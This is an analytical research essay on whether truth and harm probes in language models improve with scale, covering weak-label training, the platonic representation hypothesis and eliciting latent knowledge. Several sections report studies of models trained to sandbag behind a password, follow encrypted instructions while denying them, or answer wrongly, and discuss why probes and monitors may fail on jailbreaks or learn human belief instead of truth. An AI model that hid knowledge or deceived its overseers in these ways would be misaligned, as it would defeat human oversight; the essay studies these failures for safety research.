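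The all-layer probe doesn't require these choices, and its error still falls with size, but it uses more layers in larger models, from 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 80 in Qwen2.5-72B. To check whether the extra layers explain the drop, Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models that have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B. Across the six tasks, the larger model's error was about 30% lower on average, as their scaling law predicts from the parameter counts alone.

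The transfer studies are more vulnerable to the choice of layer, because Marks and Tegmark compared models at one layer each, as did Bao and colleagues. The reversals in Llama-2-7B are some of the best evidence against the knowledge explanation, but they could come from probing too early a layer, like the reversals Poulis and colleagues found in an 8B model.

The scoring rule is less of a concern. Steady improvement can look like a plateau because AUROC can't exceed 1, or look sudden if the score depends on a pass mark, as in Bao and colleagues' count. But neither effect would produce a consistent trend across 20 models if nothing were improving. Wu and Wei also measured what share of positive examples a probe misses when it falsely flags only 1% or 0.1% of the negative ones, and their laws fitted these rates about as well.

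### Separating concept from knowledge

I would rule out extra probe weights, extra layers and the choice of metric as explanations of Wu and Wei's trend for truth. Word cues can probably explain only a little of it, but larger models' greater knowledge could explain nearly all of it. The transfer results suggest that something more than knowledge is involved, but they come from a few models, each probed at a single layer. Whether larger models have a better concept of truth therefore depends on whether those results hold when someone probes every layer.

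For harm, held-out scores rule out extra probe weights as the explanation in the same way, and the comparison between the 14B and 32B models is clearer than it is for truth. Word cues and comprehension both remain serious possible explanations. A model has to understand what a request would lead to before it can represent the request as harmful, and the harm dataset isn't limited to requests that the smallest model understands. There is also no equivalent of the negation test for harm across several model sizes, so the evidence for a better concept is considerably weaker than it is for truth.

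A better filter would help separate having a better concept of truth from knowing more facts. Researchers could ask the smallest model in a family about both versions of each fact in five different wordings, and keep only the facts for which it answers all ten questions correctly. A model that guessed would pass at most one fact in 1,024. They could then train probes on plain statements about these facts and test them on negated ones, at every layer and every model size. If the smallest model's best layer did as well as the largest model's, knowledge and layer choice would be enough to explain the trend. A remaining gap would be good evidence that larger models have a better concept.

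The OLMo-3 checkpoints allow an easier test. The 7B model after its second training stage and the 32B model after its first have almost the same probe error for truth, 0.105 and 0.103. If they also answer about the same share of factual questions correctly, probe error may depend on knowledge regardless of model size. If the 32B model answers noticeably fewer correctly, size must contribute something other than knowledge.

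For harm, a test of transfer across datasets and model sizes could also check whether word cues explain the trend. Researchers could train a bag-of-words classifier on the same data as the probes and pick out the test pairs that it ranks wrongly. If probes still improve with size on those pairs, simple word cues can't explain the improvement.

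## Do weak labels recover truth and harm more easily in larger models?

Nearly all the probes discussed so far learned from correct labels. Whether a probe also works well when trained on weak labels depends on how many of the labels are wrong, but even more on whether the model can predict which ones are wrong.

### Random errors

Suppose a supervisor labels equal numbers of true and false statements and gets each label wrong with probability η, whatever the statement says. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the average activations of the true and false statements. The statements labelled true then have the average (1 − η)μ⁺ + ημ⁻, those labelled false have the average ημ⁺ + (1 − η)μ⁻, and the difference between the two is

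(1 − 2η)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The labeling errors shorten the difference-in-means vector but don't change its direction, so with enough labels the probe ranks statements as it would with correct labels. This holds even if the supervisor mislabels false statements more often than true ones, as long as the labels are better than guessing, because the means of the two labeled groups still lie on the line between μ⁺ and μ⁻.

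Random errors raise the number of labels needed. At an error rate of η, the direction shrinks to 1 − 2η times its original length while the noise in its estimate stays about the same, so restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. With 20% errors, that is about 2.8 times as many, which would raise the requirement in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example from about 900 labels per class to about 2,500. With 40% errors, it is 25 times as many.

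Greater separability can easily make up for a factor of 2.8. In Wu and Wei's experiments with correct labels, the probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B needed about 34 times as many labels as the probe on Qwen2.5-72B for its error to fall halfway from chance level to its floor. If human mistakes were random, the hopeful argument about imperfect labels would be sound, at least for probes.

### Errors that follow a pattern

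People's mistakes usually have a pattern. For example, a moderator who judges requests by their vocabulary will always flag "How can I kill a Python process?", and collecting more of this moderator's labels won't correct the error.

The two-feature model from the Paris example shows how such labels affect a probe. Each statement has the activation (p·t, q·a), where t records whether the statement is true and a records whether its words go together. Suppose 80% of the statements are plain (a = t), 20% are negated (a = −t), and half of each kind are true. The supervisor overlooks the word "not" and labels a statement true whenever its words go together. These labels are right for all the plain statements and wrong for all the negated ones, so they are 80% accurate.

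The statements that this supervisor labels true all have a = +1, and their average t is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A difference-in-means probe therefore points along (0.6p, q). A true negated statement scores 0.6p² − q², so the probe classifies negated statements correctly only if 0.6p² exceeds q². If 20% of the labels were wrong at random instead, the probe would point along (p, 0.6q), and p² would only have to exceed 0.6q².

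| Model | Errors in 20% of labels | Score of a true plain statement | Score of a true negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2, q = 1 | Random | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| p = 2, q = 1 | Systematic | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| p = 2, q = 2 | Random | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| p = 2, q = 2 | Systematic | +6.4 | −1.6 |

After training on labels that are 80% accurate, a student with p = 2 and q = 1 classifies every statement correctly. A student with p = q = 2 copies every mistake in the labels, although random errors at the same rate would not have reduced its accuracy. Truth is equally separable in the two models, since p is the same. They differ only in q, which is how strongly they represent the feature behind the supervisor's mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to harm if t records whether a request is harmful and a records whether its wording is alarming.

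For this supervisor, truth must account for more than 62.5% of the combined variance of the two features. Features unrelated to both truth and the supervisor's labels, such as topic, average out and don't change the probe's direction. So the small share of variance that Bürger and colleagues found for truth in LLaMA3-8B isn't a problem in itself.

But salience doesn't help a probe that fits its labels too closely. The weak labels equal a, so a probe along (0, 1) reproduces all of them however small q is. With many labels and unlimited training, logistic regression eventually converges to that direction. If it starts from zero weights, its first step is along the difference in means. With p = 2 and q = 1, it therefore corrects the supervisor's errors early in training and reproduces them later.

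Weak labels could work better in larger models if truth becomes more salient relative to the features behind the supervisor's mistakes. Marks and Tegmark's pictures suggest that truth may become more salient relative to association. But a larger model may also represent the supervisor's habits more clearly. For example, if people label statements by common belief, a model trained on human writing is likely to represent common belief because it helps predict what people write.

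### How much of the gap do students recover?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested weak labels on base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model (that is, trained it further) on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on these weak labels and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same larger model on correct ones. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered,

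(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. In the two-feature example, the supervisor's accuracy is 80% and the ceiling is 100%, so the student recovers the whole gap with p = 2 and q = 1 and none of it with p = q = 2.

| Task | Performance gap recovered | Change with a larger student |
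|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Fell |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

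Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but larger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap only on the language datasets. Weak labels worked poorly for predicting preferences, which of the three tasks is the closest to how companies train assistants to be harmless. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

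Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the weak labels, worked better. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made recovery slightly worse in smaller students. We would expect this difference if large models have a clear answer of their own that training on the weak labels partly overwrites.

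For the preference task, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people preferred. This was meant to make the quality of a reply more salient before the student trained on the weak labels. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, which fits the idea that salience helps, although the experiment didn't measure whether salience had increased.

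Large models also needed very few weak labels on some tasks. On seven language datasets, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the student. Small students did badly, but the largest did about as well as, or better than, students given ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. However, these models may have seen similar tasks in pretraining, and even without examples the largest did much better than small ones, so the examples may have served mainly to identify the task.

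### Separability and recovery in the same model

Testing whether better linear representations make weak labels more useful requires measuring both in the same models. Burns and colleagues came close by training linear probes on weak labels while leaving the larger (student) models unchanged. Accuracy varied with student size in much the same way as it did with fine-tuning. But they read activations only at the final layer, and Wu and Wei's results suggest that this understates linear separability much more in small models than in large ones.

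Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from the activations. It raised the average accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels from 72% to 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly fine-tuned model's own answers. So a model's activations can separate right from wrong more cleanly than its answers do, but the probe needed correct labels to find that separation.

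The most direct comparison comes from an experiment on photographs. The weak labels came from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of the test photographs right. The experiment used these labels to train linear probes on two newer networks that had been pretrained without category labels.

| Network under the probe | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Performance gap recovered |
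|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 42% |

The categories were much more separable in the second network, where accuracy with correct labels was 11.2 points higher. With AlexNet's labels, accuracy was only 3.5 points higher. The better representation made weak labels more useful, but the gain was less than a third of the gain with correct labels, and the share of the gap recovered fell. The two networks differ in architecture as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

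None of the probe or weak-label studies cited here makes this comparison for truth or harm across several sizes of one model. Wu and Wei's data would allow it. Researchers could label the harm pairs with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then train probes on the larger models, some with these labels and some with the correct ones. They could also train a probe to predict which of the small model's labels are wrong. If this probe's error fell with model size as fast as the harm probe's, better separability of harm would be much less reassuring.

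### Which mistakes do students copy?

Students in the experiments with GPT-4-family models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor on noticeably more examples than the supervisor had labeled correctly. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen every example once. The logistic regression probe in the two-feature model behaves the same way. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points, but choosing that moment requires correct labels.

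Larger student models copied fewer of the small model's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. Perhaps correct answers become more salient relative to the small model's mistakes as the student gets larger. Or perhaps a large model finds almost no pattern in those mistakes, which would make them nearly harmless. The first explanation would be encouraging for human labels, but we could infer little about them from the second, because people's mistakes may be much easier for a language model to predict.

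Burns and colleagues showed that a student's accuracy depends on the kind of errors in its labels. They took a mid-sized model's activations on school science questions and trained supervisors that used only some of the entries in each activation. The student used all the entries, so it could reproduce anything the supervisor did, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 entries. The student removed the random errors but was only about as accurate as that supervisor, so it seems to have kept the systematic ones.

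Full fine-tuning gave a similar result when each prompt included a sentence with the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to under 5% with the reward for confidence. The student presumably contained as much information about the answers as before, but the added sentence gave it an easy way to match the weak labels.

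A model that can predict human judgements very accurately would be in almost the same position as one given those judgements in its prompt. Burns and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons their results may be too optimistic. Their finding that larger students copy their weak supervisors less is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students' training included a vast amount of human writing but gave them no particular reason to model the quirks of a smaller network.

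### What a student inherits

The theory for probes is simple enough to state exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student that fits its labels as closely as it can with a weighted sum of fixed activations. They measure mistakes by squared error and divide the supervisor's error into a part I that the student can represent and a part F that it can't. The student inherits I and filters out F. It also has an error A of its own, which is the part of the correct answer that it can't represent and would miss even with perfect labels. So

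supervisor's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

The student outperforms its supervisor exactly when F is larger than A. Li and Cai attribute the special case where A is zero to Charikar and colleagues (2024).

Greater separability with correct labels means a smaller A, but a model with richer activations may also be able to represent more of the supervisor's error, which moves some of it from F to I. Suppose the supervisor's error is 5. A small model with A = 1 that filters out 4 units of error ends with an error of 2. A larger model with A = 0 that filters out only 1 unit ends with an error of 4. The larger model therefore has twice the small model's error with weak labels, even though it does better with correct ones. Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly the supervisor's mistakes become readable as models grow, which the theory doesn't predict.

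The supervisor's accuracy also isn't enough to predict how well the student will do. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors in two situations have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In simulations with structured mistakes, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its usefulness to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the mistakes had no preferred direction.

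Unlabelled data isn't always enough to determine whether the student has improved on its supervisor. In one example, two situations have the same inputs, weak labels and trained student, but the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one and 1 higher in the other. Distinguishing them requires correct labels. The number needed depends on what the weak labels leave undecided, not on the number of entries in the activations, so a small trusted set may be enough.

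Correct labels can also be worth mixing into the training data. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares ways of spending a fixed labelling budget on language tasks from the study by Burns and colleagues. Many cheap labels worked best in some cases, and fewer good ones in others. In a middle range, using both gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either kind alone. Simply pooling the labels can be wasteful, however. In the two-feature model with p = q, a difference-in-means probe reproduces the supervisor's mistakes until more than half of the pooled labels come from someone who understands negation.

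Li and Cai's equations cover probes on a fixed model but not ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the activations. All their experiments are synthetic. Their framework also covers students whose training is stopped early or whose weights are kept small. These students learn mostly the teacher's mistakes that lie along salient directions, which is why the difference-in-means probe could correct its teacher's mistakes in the two-feature model even though the activations represented them perfectly.

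### Models trained to make mistakes

A model may represent the right answer internally and still give a wrong one because its training rewarded it for matching someone's mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They used 12 datasets and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

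They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt and correct labels, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. This resembles the situation of a supervisor who can check easy answers from a trustworthy model but has to judge hard answers from an untrustworthy one. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's answers (0.53) and a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's (0.87). Recovery was higher for more capable base models, averaged over all datasets and probe types.

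This is some of the best evidence that trusted labels on easy questions recover truth better in more capable models. It doesn't show the same for mistaken labels, because the probes weren't trained on any. Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answers.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's own labels, to set the lower end of their scale. At the final layer, with Bob in the prompt, a probe trained on correct labels had an AUROC of 0.86 on the hard questions, while one trained on Bob's labels had an AUROC of 0.53. Truth was highly separable in these activations, but systematic mistakes in the labels led the probe to learn something else. This test is harsher than using an ordinary supervisor's labels, because Bob's answers carry little information about the truth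 on average and the model had learned to produce them.

When Mallen and colleagues applied probes trained on Bob's labels to prompts containing Alice, the probes kept reproducing Bob's mistakes instead of following the model's correct answers. The model therefore seems to represent what Bob would say even when it is answering as Alice, and a student can copy mistakes that are readable in this way.

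Choosing training questions that the model answers honestly helped more than doing without labels. CCS, which needs no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones.

### Safety labels

Few weak-label experiments use a task about harm. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) does, but its models were small and old even for that year. GPT-2 small labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, and GPT-2 medium learned from its labels. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750, and a student trained on correct labels 0.863, so weak labels recovered 18% of the gap. This is close to the poor results on ChatGPT preferences. ChatGPT wrote the dataset's safe prompts when asked for "safe and useful"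 ones, so many of them are probably easy to tell apart from the unsafe prompts.

Ye and colleagues also trained models to continue text without toxic language. The average toxicity score was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the strong model trained on the original data. The paper reports that the student recovered 0.373 of the gap between the weak and strong models, but that is the share that remained. By the paper's formula, the student recovered 63%. Both experiments compare a single student with a single supervisor, and neither includes a probe, so they can't show whether recovery improves with size or separability.

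### Honesty without labels for the task

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a different kind of imperfect supervision for honesty. They assumed that nobody could label the answers they cared about, and used only labels from unrelated data. Their five test settings included a Claude model that gave wrong answers when a user seemed to have harmful intentions, and another that followed encrypted instructions but denied knowing about them.

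Fine-tuning on general examples of honest behaviour raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%, the highest rate of any method. So the models partly generalized from one kind of honesty to others.

The simplest way to detect lies was to show the model its own transcript and ask whether it contained anything false. This method had an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best improvement raised it to 0.88. Truth probes were not clearly better than such methods. Other researchers had trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with simple pairs of honest and dishonest replies, and it reached an AUROC of 0.96 on role-played lies. Wang and colleagues reached 0.70 with a similar set-up on Claude Haiku 3.5, and at best 0.82 when they read only the last token. Their probes also transferred poorly to a model they had trained to hide its goals.

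They stopped working on probes after these early results, so probes might have done better with more effort. They also suggest that honesty may be an unusually hard concept to probe. Their results still count against the idea that we can easily read a capable model's honesty from its activations once we have labels for some other set of lies.

In one setting, which closely resembles a student copying a weaker teacher, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate the less capable Claude Haiku 3.5 on mathematics problems unless a password appeared in the prompt. Their best method, general honesty training combined with a prompt, recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance without the password or any labelled mathematics. Training a model to imitate a weaker one can therefore hide knowledge without erasing it. The recovery method did not depend on finding a truth direction.

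## Can the trend be extrapolated to far more capable models?

The argument that imperfect human labels will work better in far more capable models depends on six claims:

1. Truth and harm become more linearly separable, and probes for them transfer better, as models get larger.
2. This continues in models far larger than any that researchers have probed.
3. It extends to statements and requests that people can't check.
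4. What probes separate in such models is still truth or harm as we mean them.
5. Imperfect human labels pick out that concept, and not a rival that fits the labels equally well.
6. A model trained on those labels acts on the concept.

If each of the six claims had a 90% chance of being true and the claims were independent, there would be a 53% chance that all of them were true. The claims aren't independent, and the conclusion could be true even if this argument for it fails. But strong evidence for the first claim doesn't help much if a later one is doubtful.

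The first claim is well supported for separability. In Wu and Wei's data, probe error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of six tasks and five model families, for both types of probe. There is evidence from a few models that transfer improves for truth, but hardly any evidence that it improves for harm.

### Tenfold beyond 72 billion parameters

Wu and Wei fitted the error floor with a power law, E = A·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions and A and α are constants for each task and model family. Under this law, a model with ten times as many parameters has 10^(−α) times the error. The largest model they probed was Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters. The last column of this table extends their Qwen2.5 fits to a model ten times that size.

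| What the probe detects | α | Fitted error at 72.7 billion parameters | Extrapolated error at 727 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.412 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Agreement with a user's false claim | 0.411 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Harmful requests hidden in data that an agent reads | 0.189 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| False statements | 0.216 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| Content that violates a stated policy | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
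| Harmful requests inside a jailbreak | 0.207 | 0.071 | 0.044 |

A probe with an error of 0.035, which is an AUROC of 0.965, would still miss many false statements. If the scores of true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of true statements would miss 41% of false ones, compared with 54% at 72.7 billion parameters. For harmful requests, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 7%, down from 16%.

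The encouraging figure for harm applies only to plain requests, made without a jailbreak. For the jailbreak task, Wu and Wei placed requests from their harm data inside text designed to make a model comply, such as a role-play persona. They also encoded the request in about one example in five. At 72.7 billion parameters, the fitted error is nearly eight times as high as for plain requests. It also falls more slowly as models grow, so the ratio would rise to about twelve in the larger model. If the fitted law held that far, a model would need almost 20,000 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B for a probe to detect jailbroken requests as well as a probe detects plain ones in the 72B model.

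A tenfold extrapolation isn't unreasonable in itself. Wu and Wei tested a similar one within their range of model sizes by fitting the law to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models (up to 3B) and predicting the error at 32B and 72B. The median miss over 22 predictions was 0.010, and 68% were within 0.02 of the measured error. Assuming no improvement beyond 3B gave predictions within 0.02 only 23% of the time. But 0.010 is almost twice the fall that the law predicts for plain harmful requests between 72.7 and 727 billion parameters, so the extrapolated value of 0.004 is very uncertain.

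The slope also varies between model families. For truth, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the error by 0.39 in Qwen3.5, 0.46 in Gemma-4, 0.61 in Qwen2.5, 0.67 in OLMo-3 and 0.79 in Ministral-3. Starting from an error of 0.058, such an increase would therefore give an error between 0.023 and 0.046, depending on which family's slope is used. Part of this variation is probably noise, because Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 cover narrow ranges of size. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it stabilised only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest.

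The improvement could also level off. Wu and Wei fitted two other formulas that allow for a permanent minimum error, and in both the fitted minimum was at most 0.002 on every Qwen2.5 task. This is good evidence that the error isn't flattening below 72 billion parameters, but the curve could still flatten at larger sizes. Errors in the test labels would eventually flatten it anyway. If a random share *e* of the test pairs had their labels swapped, a perfect probe would have a measured error of *e*. A measured error of 0.004 on harm would therefore require fewer than about one swapped pair in 250, which is hard to achieve for a concept that people disagree about.

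### Size is a poor measure of capability

A bigger weakness is that the extrapolation is based on the number of parameters, which developers of the most capable models rarely disclose. Without that number, we couldn't predict how well a probe would work on those models even if we had an exact law.

It is also unclear which parameter count to use for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One such model in the Qwen3.5 family has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. Its last-token probe for truth had an error of 0.044, which is between the family's fitted predictions of 0.028 for an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion. Wu and Wei found a similar result for a Gemma-4 model and left open which count to use in the law.

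Models also improve without getting larger. Wu and Wei's fitted line for Qwen3.5, a newer family than Qwen2.5, gives an error on truth of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 needs about 73 billion to match that. Whatever changed between the two families lowered the error as much as a roughly eightfold increase in size would have.

This could make the extrapolation too pessimistic if capability is what matters and developers keep finding ways to raise it without adding parameters. But different ways of raising capability may affect probes differently. Further training after pretraining lowered the error in OLMo-3. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B also had further training, but their errors were 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that the line for Qwen3.5 base models predicts. Burns and colleagues add that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, which might learn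 in qualitatively different ways from current ones.

Probes for truth will therefore likely improve somewhat further on the kind of data that Wu and Wei used. There is much less reason to trust any particular number predicted for a far more capable model.

### Facts with known answers

All of Wu and Wei's true statements come from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and other subjects. Some are obscure, but people have recorded all of them. The extrapolated error of 0.035 is therefore an estimate of how well a probe would sort known facts, such as who directed a film.

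Burns and colleagues are concerned with different questions, such as whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. They point out that today's models have read a lot of text in which people answer questions correctly, which may make the right answers artificially easy to elicit. A superhuman model would have to work out some of its knowledge, and this knowledge might be harder to elicit.

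A probe could fail on such questions in two ways. The model may not have worked out the answer by the point where the probe reads its activations, which is one possible reason Poulis and colleagues' probes did badly on statements that required counting. Or the model may have the answer but represent it along a direction that the probe didn't learn from simple facts.

The best reason for optimism is that probes trained on easy questions can work on harder ones. Mallen and colleagues found this in models trained to make mistakes, and the more capable models did better. But their models were small, and the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions.

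The last point is unavoidable, because we can't compute an AUROC without correct labels. Researchers can still approximate the case of statements that nobody can check by training probes only on statements that people can judge unaided, then testing them on statements that took much more effort to verify, such as mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs. If the gap in AUROC between the two kinds of statement shrank steadily over a wide range of model sizes, extrapolating to those uncheckable statements would be much more believable.

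### Natural abstractions and converging models

Even a probe that works perfectly on everything we can check might detect something other than truth elsewhere. One reason to think it won't is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which Burns and colleagues describe as a tendency for neural networks to develop abstractions that are easier to elicit.

The idea is that the world makes some summaries more useful than others. A litre of gas contains far more molecules than anyone could track, but we can predict most of its large-scale behaviour from its temperature, pressure and volume. Any system that predicts gases well, human or artificial, will probably use these quantities. If truth and harm are like temperature, a far more capable model should represent them too, in a form we would recognize.

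Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested a related hypothesis more directly. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They gave language models captions from Wikipedia and gave vision models the matching images. For each example, they found the nearest neighbours in each model's activations and calculated the share that the two models had in common. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

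They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for a model that has to perform many tasks. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best one. Neural networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and may do so more strongly as they grow.

Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealized world made of separate events. Suppose a model learns which observations tend to occur close together, and represents observations so that the similarity between *a* and *b* is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

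log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing the two together. This is log 2 if they occur together twice as often as chance would predict. If every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones, then the probabilities are the same for images and sentences as for the events themselves. A model trained on images and one trained on text would therefore learn the same similarities.

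The proof doesn't hold when observations lose information, as almost all real ones do. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can't converge on the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. They suggest that agreement can then rise only up to a limit set by the information they share. People would have less information than superhuman models, so convergence among capable models doesn't imply that they will converge on our concepts.

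The measured agreement was also modest, with a highest score of 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Chance gives about 0.01 when each of 1,024 examples has ten neighbours, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often try to make AI systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds are possible.

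*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later questioned how much is converging, finding that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated activations. One reason is that activations with many entries look similar by chance when there are few examples. The other is that researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

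They corrected for both by shuffling the examples so that captions no longer matched their images, then measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its score on linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which examples are close to each other, but they found little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement.

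This conclusion is still disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so wider convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global scores also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

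Two models can have the same nearest neighbours for every statement even if one has a clear truth direction and the other has none. Suppose a dataset has eleven statements on each topic, some true and some false, and that statements on the same topic lie close together in both models. The ten nearest neighbours of any statement are then the other ten on its topic, so the two models have an overlap of 1. Topic, grammar and wording usually account for more of the variation between activations than truth does, so overlap scores probably reflect mostly those features.

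The natural abstraction hypothesis also gives only limited support for truth probes. If it is right, a capable model should clearly represent both truth and common belief, because what people believe is also a useful summary of the world, especially for a model that learns by predicting what people write. We can't infer from the hypothesis which of the two a probe will find.

### Concepts that become clearer and then stranger

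In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, that very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat better ones have confused concepts because they aren't capable enough to represent the right ones. More capable models would have crisp concepts that people recognize. Beyond human performance, the concepts would become increasingly alien because the model would have found better ones than ours.

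This conjecture is a serious problem for extrapolation because it fits the data so far. In Marks and Tegmark's pictures, surface features give way to something like truth between 7 and 70 billion parameters, as we would expect if concepts were going from confused to crisp. We therefore can't tell from steady improvement up to 72 billion parameters whether the trend will continue or later reverse.

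However, the conjecture is an informed guess, and no measurements support the downward part of the curve. A probe also requires only that a weighted sum of the activations tracks a human concept, not that the model thinks in human concepts. A model with much better concepts than ours would still need ours to predict what people write or to talk with them, just as a physicist who thinks of heat as molecular motion can still say whether a room feels warm.

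This reply is convincing for ordinary statements but weaker for the ones that matter most here. Training a model to predict human text rewards it for translating its own concepts into ours on subjects people already write about, but much less on questions people have never been able to answer. So the translation might be excellent on every statement in a test set and poor or absent outside it.

### Reporting the truth or predicting human belief

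Even if a far more capable model represents truth clearly and people label only statements they have checked carefully, their labels might still fail to pick out truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The system can predict what will happen in the vault, including things the camera doesn't show. We would like to train a reporter that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the training answers based on the camera footage.

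A reporter could learn to answer from what the system knows about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe. If the diamond is in plain view, both reporters answer that it's there, and if a thief visibly takes it, both answer that it's gone. They disagree only if a thief fools the camera, for example by putting a photograph of the diamond in front of it. Then the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second that it's still there.

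The truthful reporter and the one that predicts human belief give the same answers on every example that people label correctly, so no amount of correct labels of this kind can favour the truthful one. Mistakes in the labels favour the one that predicts human belief, because its answers match the mistaken labels too. If the camera fools people in 2% of the training examples, the truthful reporter's answers differ from 2% of the labels.

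Human belief plays the role here that association played in the Paris example. Negated statements corrected the probe in that example. Correcting it here would require examples where truth and human belief differ, but people can't label those correctly because they hold the mistaken belief themselves.

The same problem affects measurements of the trend, since tests on well-known facts can't distinguish truth from common belief. When probe error falls as models grow, truth, human belief, or both may be becoming easier to read.

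The pretence test by Ying and colleagues, which labels true statements as lies, gives some idea of what a probe learns when two concepts fit its labels. A probe trained on that data could learn to flag either statements that are literally true or statements that the user doesn't expect. On ordinary statements, where the user expects the truth, the first rule would give an AUROC of 0 and the second would give 1. The probe's AUROC was about 0.28, so it seems to have learned something between the two, closer to literal truth but not a reliable version of either.

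Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument shows that a reporter might learn to predict human belief, not that it probably will. Several things could make a reporter more likely to learn to answer truthfully.

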